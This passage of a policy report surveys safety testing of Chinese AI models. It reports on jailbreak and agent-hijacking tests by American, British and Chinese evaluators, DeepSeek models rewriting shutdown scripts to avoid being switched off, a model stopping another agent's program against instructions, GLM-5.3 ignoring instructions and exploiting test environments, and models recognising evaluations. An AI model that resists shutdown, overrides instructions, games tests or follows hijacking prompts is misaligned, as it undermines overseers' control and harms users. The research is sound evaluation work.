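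Some of the testing still applies when a developer publishes a model's weights. The standard defines model-generated content as raw output before filtering, so the 90% requirement applies to the model itself. Training data must also pass its checks before use. If a developer files a model and then publishes the same weights, downloaders get a model whose content was tested without guardrails. This helps explain Webster's observation that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. Downloaders get no equivalent assurance about hacking or pathogens.

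Most of the large developers run services in China as well as publishing weights, so they will have filed something with regulators. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the filed version of a model is the same as the downloadable one. Beijing may close part of this gap. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs of a system with different rules for different levels of risk.

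### Where else companies disclose

Transparency pages are the easiest place to look, and DeepSeek has one in English. It gives more information about the company's priorities than about its tests. Its examples of misuse are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, which is close to the CAC's list. It omits cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which DeepSeek put at the centre of its later policy, in December 2026. Either the company's thinking changed, or it wrote the earlier page mainly to satisfy Chinese rules on informing users. The second seems likely for much of the text, which devotes a lot of space to users' rights and warnings that answers may be wrong.

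Alibaba went further in 2025 by publishing a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening tools, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Descriptions of methods like this wouldn't have counted in SemiAnalysis's review, nor would the general practices that companies disclosed through CAICT in July 2025. CAICT also publishes its own findings about companies' models. A search limited to the developers' websites would miss CAICT's security assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported.

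Share prospectuses are a newer source. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found their prospectuses rich in information about the companies' views on AI and internal culture. A prospectus carries more weight than a pledge because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. People who compare model cards don't usually read securities filings, even though Hong Kong prospectuses are also available in English.

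Zhipu warned investors in its IPO prospectus about content censorship, data security and restrictions on military use, according to *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, an article on the small news site The Biggish. These regulatory risks are weak evidence for the finding by Graylin and colleagues that Chinese companies treat safety as compliance, because any prospectus lists risks that could cost shareholders money, and an American developer's would also include many regulatory ones.

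MiniMax's prospectus is harder to use. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes it and Zhipu's prospectus as a new way to see the "safety narratives" inside large Chinese developers. Such narratives can show whether managers think about misuse at all, but not how a model performed.

### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated the frontier risks of its models and not published the results. Chang and Hsiao recount the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. Nobody has said when the evaluation took place or what it covered, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

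The report is plausible, since DeepSeek published a different set of safety tests in *Nature* that same month and so had people who could do the work. But the description is vague. Chang and Hsiao write of risks to "public safety and social stability", which could mean biological weapons and runaway AI but could almost as easily describe the content assessment that every chatbot provider files. Calling it a frontier risk evaluation suggests more than a content assessment, but this can't be confirmed without a list of the tests.

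Chang and Hsiao report that the Chinese authorities are watchful about AI risks, and that Chinese companies stay discreet to protect market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published risk reports help them raise money. A Chinese company that announced a dangerous capability might have trouble with both regulators and investors.

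This explanation makes sense for 2025 but fits 2026 less well. Zhipu openly advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability and still released the weights early. If officials punished Zhipu for this, they didn't do so visibly. DeepSeek's removal of its risk policy within a day may reflect official caution or a mistake in the document. A simpler explanation also fits most companies: hardly anyone whose opinion mattered to them was asking for the results. When the *Nature* referees asked, DeepSeek answered. Fang Liang, quoted by tech360.tv, thought other Chinese companies might also open up if they wanted to publish in leading journals.

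### Unpublished, therefore untested?

The argument that a developer's silence means it did no testing depends partly on the developer having published nothing. Developers often have published no test results for a named model, but a researcher can wrongly conclude this if the search omits Chinese-language reports, CAICT material and prospectuses, or begins after a company has taken a document down.

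The argument fails mostly because of its other premise, that a developer that had tested its model would have published the results. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have tested whether their models can help with biological weapons. If 90% of those 50 publish their results, the other 5 stay silent along with the 50 that never tested, so only about 9% of the silent developers have tested. If 20% publish, 40 that tested stay silent, and the share of silent developers that have tested rises to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show why silence would be more alarming from OpenAI, which normally publishes such results, than from Baidu.

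SemiAnalysis's count doesn't show whether Chinese developers rarely test their models or rarely publish the results, because either would produce the same count. The filing system does rule out the broadest claim, that they do no safety testing. A developer with an approved chatbot in China has almost certainly tested it for political content, discrimination and the rest of the 31 risks.

Chinese companies send regulators safety assessments, but the standard behind those assessments doesn't require any questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A company might add such tests voluntarily, as DeepSeek reportedly did, but one anonymous report about DeepSeek isn't evidence about Tencent or ByteDance. Even a thorough private test protects people only if the company is prepared to act on a bad result. Companies also have some reason to publish good results, particularly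 when they sell to foreign banks or governments that worry about Chinese models. Their continued silence is therefore mild evidence that the results are poor or don't exist, rather than a sign of diligence.

The filed services went through a content test, but Chinese rules didn't require tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Whether Baidu or Moonshot privately ran such tests is unknown, so "no published evidence" is a fairer description than "no testing". Stanford CRFM's transparency index rightly marks its blanks "Not disclosed".

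Someone deciding whether to run GLM-5.3 in a hospital can't use private test results, however good they are. DeepSeek promised in its December policy to publish a summary of test results with each general-purpose release, so it will be easier to interpret a future release that comes without one.

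## Jailbreak and misuse tests by foreign governments and security firms

If outsiders can download a developer's model, they can run their own safety tests without waiting for the developer's results. Since January 2025, security firms and the American and British governments have tested models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot to see whether they would help with cyberattacks, weapons and other crimes. The models usually helped, although some refused when asked openly.

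### How a jailbreak test works

A tester starts with a set of harmful requests, such as requests for malware or for help with a poison, and sends them unchanged to measure how often the model refuses undisguised requests. The tester then uses an attack, which alters the requests in a way that may defeat the model's training, and sends them again. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each answer gave the help requested. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack worked, so a model that complies with 45 of 50 altered requests has a rate of 90%.

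The attack success rate depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test. HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests, covers copyright violations as well as chemical weapons, and a model may reasonably treat the two differently. The number of attempts matters too. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Some judges count any answer that complies as a success, while others check whether it contains useful detail.

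A model that answers a high share of harmful requests isn't necessarily very dangerous. A weak model that answers every question about hacking may do less harm than a strong one that answers one in ten. Testers therefore also measure capability, for example by asking a model to attack a simulated company network.

### Why hosted models and downloaded weights give different results

A test of downloaded weights covers only the refusals that the developer trained into the model, without the guardrails that a test of the hosted version would include. DeepSeek, for example, rated R1 safer with its risk-control system running than without it.

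The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, describes its jailbreak results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse those models, because people who have the weights can remove the trained refusals.

### DeepSeek in 2025

The first widely reported test came within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, used an automated attack to try to make R1 answer 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. People helped check whether each attempt had succeeded. The attack worked on all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

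In the same test, OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of requests and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96%, or 48 of 50, according to Futurism. A model that complies 96% of the time would comply with all 50 requests, as R1 did, in about one test out of eight. The test therefore didn't establish that R1 was worse than Llama, though R1 was clearly worse than o1-preview.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. The test compared finished models, not training methods, so it couldn't establish this. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had put little work into making R1 refuse harmful requests. Cisco also sells third-party guardrails and used the result to recommend them.

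CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models followed on 30 September 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had created CAISI that June out of the US AI Safety Institute, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evaluators compared DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

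NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. Because hijacking harms the user, even a company with no interest in weapons research has reason to care about this result.

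### The 2026 models

CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but reported no jailbreak results. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and found it cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

On 11 May, FAR.AI, an American non-profit research organisation, published tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). Its researchers used DeepSeek's official API to ask for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but when the researchers used jailbreaks it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model was nearly as capable at biology, chemistry and coding as the original. One of the jailbreaks had circulated on social media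 for an earlier DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested open models on cyberattacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the models' trained refusals were barely an obstacle. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code), but the testers easily got past the refusals. An attempt on the institute's simulated company network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network, but at that price an attacker can afford many more attempts.

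Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first alone and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one might not have helped a criminal much.

None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open models but less time than the American closed models.

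The results were worse for tasks without an obviously malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing working exploits. Some of this compliance is useful, since a legitimate security researcher might make the same requests, and Hugging Face had relied on GLM-5.2 for its defence. But if the model cannot distinguish attackers from researchers, it will help attackers too.

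GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the test doesn't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon. Zhipu had published no safeguard results for comparison.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted all the offensive cyber work in the joint British and American test that month. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

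Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Zhipu's own benchmark scores. In August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is built into the weights that users download.

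Anthropic researchers used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3 came close in exploit tests to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability.

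In October, the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3's released weights through 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although Irregular had told it not to. The violation was small, but disregarding instructions matters more in a model that can carry out attacks.

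The table brings together the safeguard results.

| Developer and model | Date | Tester | Form of access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Cisco, Singer and colleagues | Not stated | Gave in on 50 of 50 requests |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | CAISI, in NIST | Downloaded weights | Complied with 94% of requests under attack |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | FAR.AI, Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek's API | Refused all direct requests; gave in to 98–100% under attack |
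| DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | UK AISI | Hosted by someone other than DeepSeek | Occasionally refused cyber tasks |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | Downloaded weights | Refused most malicious cyber requests, but no exploit tasks |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Before the weights were public | Safeguards didn't prevent offensive cyber work |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues | Released model | Safeguards bypassed 64–100% of the time |
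| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Irregular, in Pogorelec | Downloaded weights | Refused none of 13 attack scenarios |

These tests leave out most of the eight developers. Foreign governments have mostly tested the strongest open models, and CAISI has focused much less on Alibaba's Qwen than on DeepSeek. Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and MiniMax are missing from the table, but their absence is not evidence that their safeguards are better.

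### Are the comparisons fair?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without any guardrails around the model, but left the American models' guardrails on. The gap in results therefore doesn't measure how well each company trained its model to refuse. In a hypothetical case, if an American and a Chinese model would each comply with 40% of jailbroken requests by themselves, and the American company's guardrails caught four-fifths of those, the test would show 40% compliance for the Chinese model and 8% for the American one.

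For someone deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on their own servers, though, CAISI's set-up is the right one, because Zhipu chose to release the model without the guardrails. The objection would be stronger if the Chinese models resisted attacks when their developers hosted them, but FAR.AI's attacks worked through DeepSeek's own API.

CAISI turns off the guardrails on American models when it measures capability, because that test measures what a model can do. This is consistent with its safeguard test, which measures what a member of the public can get from the model.

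The age of the American models is a smaller problem. Cisco compared R1 with models from 2024, when American safeguards were often poor as well. In 2025 CAISI used newer models, including GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1, and it later compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The figures of 94% and 8% still circulate, but they describe models that have since had several successors, so they aren't a reliable measure of the gap in late 2026.

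The testers' interests deserve more suspicion. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Lutnick presented the 2025 findings as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Chinese regulators, who require models to uphold "core socialist values", might consider some of those answers a success. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous.

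But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, which an agency trying only to discredit Chinese models would have left out. UK AISI has criticized American models too, reporting in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. DeepSeek itself acknowledged in *Nature* that a jailbroken copy of R1 could give dangerous help. Chinese evaluators, including Concordia AI and Fangcun, have also run their own tests, which are harder to dismiss as American politics.

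Weak safeguards are not unique to China. In its first trends report, in December 2025, UK AISI said that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Two months later the institute announced an automated attack that could defeat even the best-defended systems. Systems differ in how much effort an attacker needs, since a criminal who can reuse an old jailbreak from social media doesn't need the skills of a government research team.

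### Which promises do the results bear on?

DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry commitments 27 days before it released R1. The commitments include red-teaming before each release, and a red team should find the sort of attack that cost Cisco less than $50. But they don't set a standard that a model must meet, so DeepSeek could have found the weakness and released R1 anyway without breaking them.

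FAR.AI's result is harder to excuse. By 2026 DeepSeek had been a signatory for more than a year, and a red team that only tried known public jailbreaks would have found the one that still worked on V4 Pro. DeepSeek either didn't check or launched the model anyway. The hijacking result relates to a different clause, in which signatories promise to research agent safety but not to reach any particular level of safety.

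Zhipu agreed in the Seoul commitments to keep severe risks below a threshold, but it hasn't published one, so even a 100% bypass rate in these tests can't show that it broke that commitment. The GLM-5.3 results raise doubts about whether Zhipu has taken the "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects that it promised under the Chinese commitments, but "appropriate" is too vague a standard to settle the question.

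Moonshot signed neither pledge, so it did not break a promise when Kimi K3 attempted the attacks. The result is relevant only to Beijing's own calls to prevent misuse, which Moonshot never agreed to carry out.

### Did safeguards improve between 2025 and 2026?

DeepSeek's models showed no clear improvement in resisting attacks. They complied with 100% of harmful requests in Cisco's test, 94% in CAISI's and 98% to 100% in FAR.AI's. The tests used different requests and attacks, so the small differences between these rates are not evidence of change, but a substantial improvement should have been visible. V4 Pro did refuse every direct harmful request, which may stop a careless or impulsive user.

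Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is better evidence that a Chinese open model can resist at least some attacks. Its result doesn't show progress over time, because there is no comparable 2025 test of a Zhipu model. Anthropic's results also don't prove that GLM-5.3 was worse than GLM-5.2, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with different attacks and mostly asked questions instead of setting long tasks.

Meanwhile, the models became much better at hacking. A constant 98% bypass rate is more dangerous when the model can navigate a company's network.

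A jailbreak test might not detect Moonshot's later attempt to remove hacking knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model could agree to every request and still be less useful to an attacker, so testers would have to measure how much of an attack it can complete.

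## Tests by Chinese evaluators, including tests developers pay for

Chinese organisations also test Chinese models. On 25 November 2026, Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for. A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had tested a newer DeepSeek model without the company's help. Developers are potential customers of both organisations, which raises doubts about the tests' independence.

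### Four questions about independence

A test's independence depends on who pays for it, who designs it, who can alter or block the report, and what access the testers get. A tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its current fee is fixed. A developer that helps design the test can choose tasks its model handles well. The power to block a report may matter most, because if developers can withhold bad assessments they commissioned, the public will see only good reports, even if every assessment is accurate.

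A tester that uses the same interface as any customer doesn't need permission, but it can't look inside the model or test an unreleased version. The developer can grant deeper access, and can refuse it next time if it disliked the tester's report.

The answers in the table come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) and Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026).

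| Test | Who paid | Who designed it | Who could alter the report | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, November 2026 | DeepSeek, with the fee agreed in advance | Concordia AI | Concordia AI alone | API, without a view of the model's internals |
| Fangcun AI on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | Not DeepSeek | Fangcun AI | No sign that DeepSeek could | Public API |
| Alice and Fangcun AI on Tencent's Hy4, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Before release |

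The terms of the V4 Pro assessment are good for a paid test. DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings, and Concordia's fee didn't depend on them. Concordia still has an interest in keeping DeepSeek as a client, and it co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. But a soft report on DeepSeek would hurt its reputation outside China. In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, though being chosen isn't accreditation.

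Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It does have commercial ties, though, since it worked with Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor, the following month. It is unclear whether Tencent paid.

### What Concordia found in V4 Pro

Concordia tested the August version of the model, V4 Pro 0813, on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the results with those of the April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models.

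The main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro can help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology benchmarks, and it might help untrained people troubleshoot laboratory experiments or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Such help is as useful to vaccine researchers as it is to attackers. The model knew a great deal about chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the best model in the comparison.

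In the manipulation tests, the August version was less effective at covert manipulation than the April version because its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often, but still clearly less often than the other models.

Concordia then tested the model's safeguards with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so in the area where they helped least, they recovered less than half of the lost points.

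Even the unguarded scores are a lower bound on misuse, since Concordia worked through an API and didn't retrain the weights.

Concordia concluded that lower dangerous capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". This points to a problem with the relative tiers in the policy that DeepSeek published eight days later. V4 Pro 0813 was below the strongest open model in every area, so it would have been in the lowest tier, L1, even though its safeguards fail under attack. The policy's tests without guardrails should reveal the weakness, but DeepSeek would decide whether to act on it.

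### Models that resist being switched off

The finding that made headlines was that V4 Pro, without guardrails, rewrote a shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down. With guardrails on, it did so in 12%. In a typical test of this kind, a model working through tasks on a computer learns that a script is about to shut the machine down, and it can edit the script.

Concordia also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. V4 Pro is therefore unlikely to escape human control at present. The shutdown result is more worrying as a sign of what a stronger model with the same tendencies might do.

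Fangcun's tests give a better idea of where the behavior comes from. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, a version DeepSeek released on 17 October, to see whether an agent based on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

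Fangcun's explanation was that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". An unfinished task gives the model a reason to keep the machine running, and a clear instruction mostly outweighs that reason. If the model were trying to survive no matter what, one more sentence in its instructions shouldn't make so much difference.

That is only partly reassuring, because operators have to think of including the instruction, and 2% is a lot of failures for a popular model. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, where it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Even clear instructions didn't always work. During one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that program.

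The 39% and Concordia's 40% come from different models and different testers, so one result doesn't replicate the other. The safer conclusion is that two DeepSeek models often interfere with a shutdown in tests when nothing tells or forces them not to. Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash behaved better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, and when it had explicit instructions to allow a shutdown.

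Testing ran from 4 to 25 October, so it began 13 days before the release of the version Fangcun named. The early tests presumably covered the older models used for comparison.

### When a model recognises the test

Both testers warned in their results that the models often showed evaluation awareness, meaning they recognised they were being tested. Concordia checked its logs for signs of this and found them frequently in two well-known benchmarks, one on shutdown resistance and one called Agentic Misalignment.

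*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu using Anthropic scenarios in which a model's goals or continued operation are under threat. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Neo Research attributed the increase to the models' growing general ability, so the increase isn't evidence that any developer trained a model to cheat.

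The usual concern is that a model behaves well because it detects that it is being watched, but a model could also behave worse in a test. If it treats the shutdown script as part of a puzzle with nothing real at stake, it may rewrite the script as the apparent solution. Suppose a model recognises the test in 60 of 100 runs. The tester would report 40% in both of the cases below, which use invented numbers.

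| Type of model | Rewrites the script when it recognises the test (60 runs) | Rewrites it when it doesn't (40 runs) | Reported rate | Likely rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its best behaviour | 18 runs, or 30% | 22 runs, or 55% | 40% | 55% |
| Treats the test as a puzzle | 36 runs, or 60% | 4 runs, or 10% | 40% | 10% |

Publishing the two rates separately would only partly solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios help only until models learn to recognise those too.

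So the 40% is a poor estimate of how often V4 Pro would resist a shutdown in a real office. The drop from 40% to 12% is better evidence that guardrails help, as long as the model was as likely to suspect a test with them as without them. Evaluation awareness is also a smaller problem for the jailbreak results, because a model that explains how to attack a hospital network has disclosed the method even if it suspected a test.

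Capability scores can also be inaccurate. Concordia saw V4 Pro look up answers or exploit holes in the testing environment instead of solving the problem, much as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had in Irregular's tests. Concordia found few such shortcuts, but each one makes a model look more capable than it is. It also checked for contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, and for refusals, which make a model look less capable.

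### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares many models over time, while an assessment like the one of V4 Pro covers one model at one moment. The platform includes companies that foreign governments have mostly ignored. It combines a model's capabilities and how safely it behaves into a risk index for each area, so a model is rated riskier if it becomes more capable but its safeguards stay the same.

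An earlier summary of the platform's results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, shows that the highest index reached by any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early in the three misuse areas and then declined, while Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, and xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so their overall risk was higher.

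In 2026 the trends diverged. Misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to a summary of the platform's first-quarter report in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China on 29 May. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for malware and reward the model for refusing them, but it's much harder to list every way an agent might overstep during a six-hour task.

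In the next update, on 12 August, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the finding about misuse safeguards, because an index can rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't weakened, and Kimi K3 had come out in July. But earlier increases had been 17% to 50%, and Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform only 24 days before the update, so part of the jump could come from a new way of measuring. Comparing old and new models under the same version would show whether it did.

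Concordia chose the threshold, and a developer whose model crosses it doesn't have to do anything. The platform does better on two of the four questions about independence, because Concordia designs the tests and decides what to publish. But Concordia may have a conflict of interest, because it now compares DeepSeek, a paying client, with DeepSeek's competitors.

### What CAICT tests and what it publishes

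CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, is the tester closest to the state. Its AI Safety Benchmark began in 2024 and covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. According to Concordia AI, the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (confident false statements) and the security of coding models, including the 15 from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT therefore published no results that year for most of the original framework.

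Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, nominally reversed the trend. CAICT added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. It also added a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The mandatory test for chatbots does not cover these frontier safety subjects.

CAICT has published little from its list of new test subjects. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many didn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new subjects, and Concordia couldn't tell when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

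The results for agents fit the other Chinese findings. Models have become better at avoiding harmful statements but still don't reliably avoid harmful actions. This is roughly what one would expect from developers whose only compulsory test consists of questions and answers.

CAICT also publishes its results without the developers' names. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, and it lets CAICT describe problems across the industry frankly. But a hospital can't use the results to choose between Qwen and GLM, and a developer loses no customers over a bad score. CAICT has another reason to be tactful, because it organised the Chinese industry commitments and depends on the signatories' cooperation.

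### Do Chinese and foreign testers agree?

Concordia's results mostly agree with those of American and British evaluators on DeepSeek, where there is enough evidence to compare them. Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the best models, and CAISI had put the April version's general capabilities about eight months behind the American frontier. Concordia's jailbreaks removed most of the model's protection, and FAR.AI's had worked almost every time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro got less far into a simulated network than a leading American model, which is consistent with Concordia's view that it couldn't complete a real attack alone.

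Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because testers around the world share benchmarks. If the models recognise Anthropic's scenarios, testers using them in Beijing, Singapore and London will all misjudge the models in the same way.

The testers differ on guardrails. Concordia found that they considerably improved V4 Pro's resistance and made it at least as safe as comparable open models. FAR.AI had bypassed the protections on DeepSeek's own API in May. Both findings can be right, because FAR.AI tested an earlier version, and guardrails that stop many attacks may still miss a jailbreak that someone has already perfected. A second tester needs to confirm the large improvement Concordia reports between April and August. If confirmed, it would be the first clear sign that DeepSeek's safeguards are getting better.

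The evaluators also have different priorities. CAISI's 2025 tests included Communist Party narratives and agent hijacking, which are not among Concordia's five areas. Concordia and Fangcun put more effort into shutdown and deception, the behaviour closest to Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control".

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants to go beyond informal agreement. He chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, and at its first meeting in March 2026 he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. A foreign government could use a document like Concordia's assessment, which names the model and its competitors, but not CAICT's anonymous results.

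### What the paid report says about DeepSeek

DeepSeek gave up the right to block the report, a risk no rule required it to take. This was a change for the company, which hadn't answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey earlier in the year, according to Axios. It was also unusual in China. 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*, notes that the companies commissioning such audits had mostly been American.

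The risk was smaller than it looks, however, because the weakness of V4 Pro's safeguards was already public and the new report also contained good news for the company. It described a large improvement on the previous version and less dangerous capabilities than rivals' models, and a developer that wants to keep publishing weights can use both findings.

The report's timing further reduced the risk to DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out V4 Pro, and from the 14th it sent all API requests for the model to V4.1 Flash. Concordia's report came out ten weeks later. Because DeepSeek had already stopped serving the model, the report couldn't delay a launch or lose the company many customers, though it was still useful to people running downloaded copies.

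Tencent's tests of Hy4 took place before release, when a bad result could still have led to changes, but neither the findings nor clear terms for the tests are public. DeepSeek's report provides both. A developer could combine the strengths of the two by letting an outsider test its next flagship before launch, with no right to suppress the result, and publishing the report along with the weights. DeepSeek has since promised to summarise outside evaluations in its model cards, but not to commission any.

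## Loss of control in the state's AI Safety Governance Framework, and what developers took up

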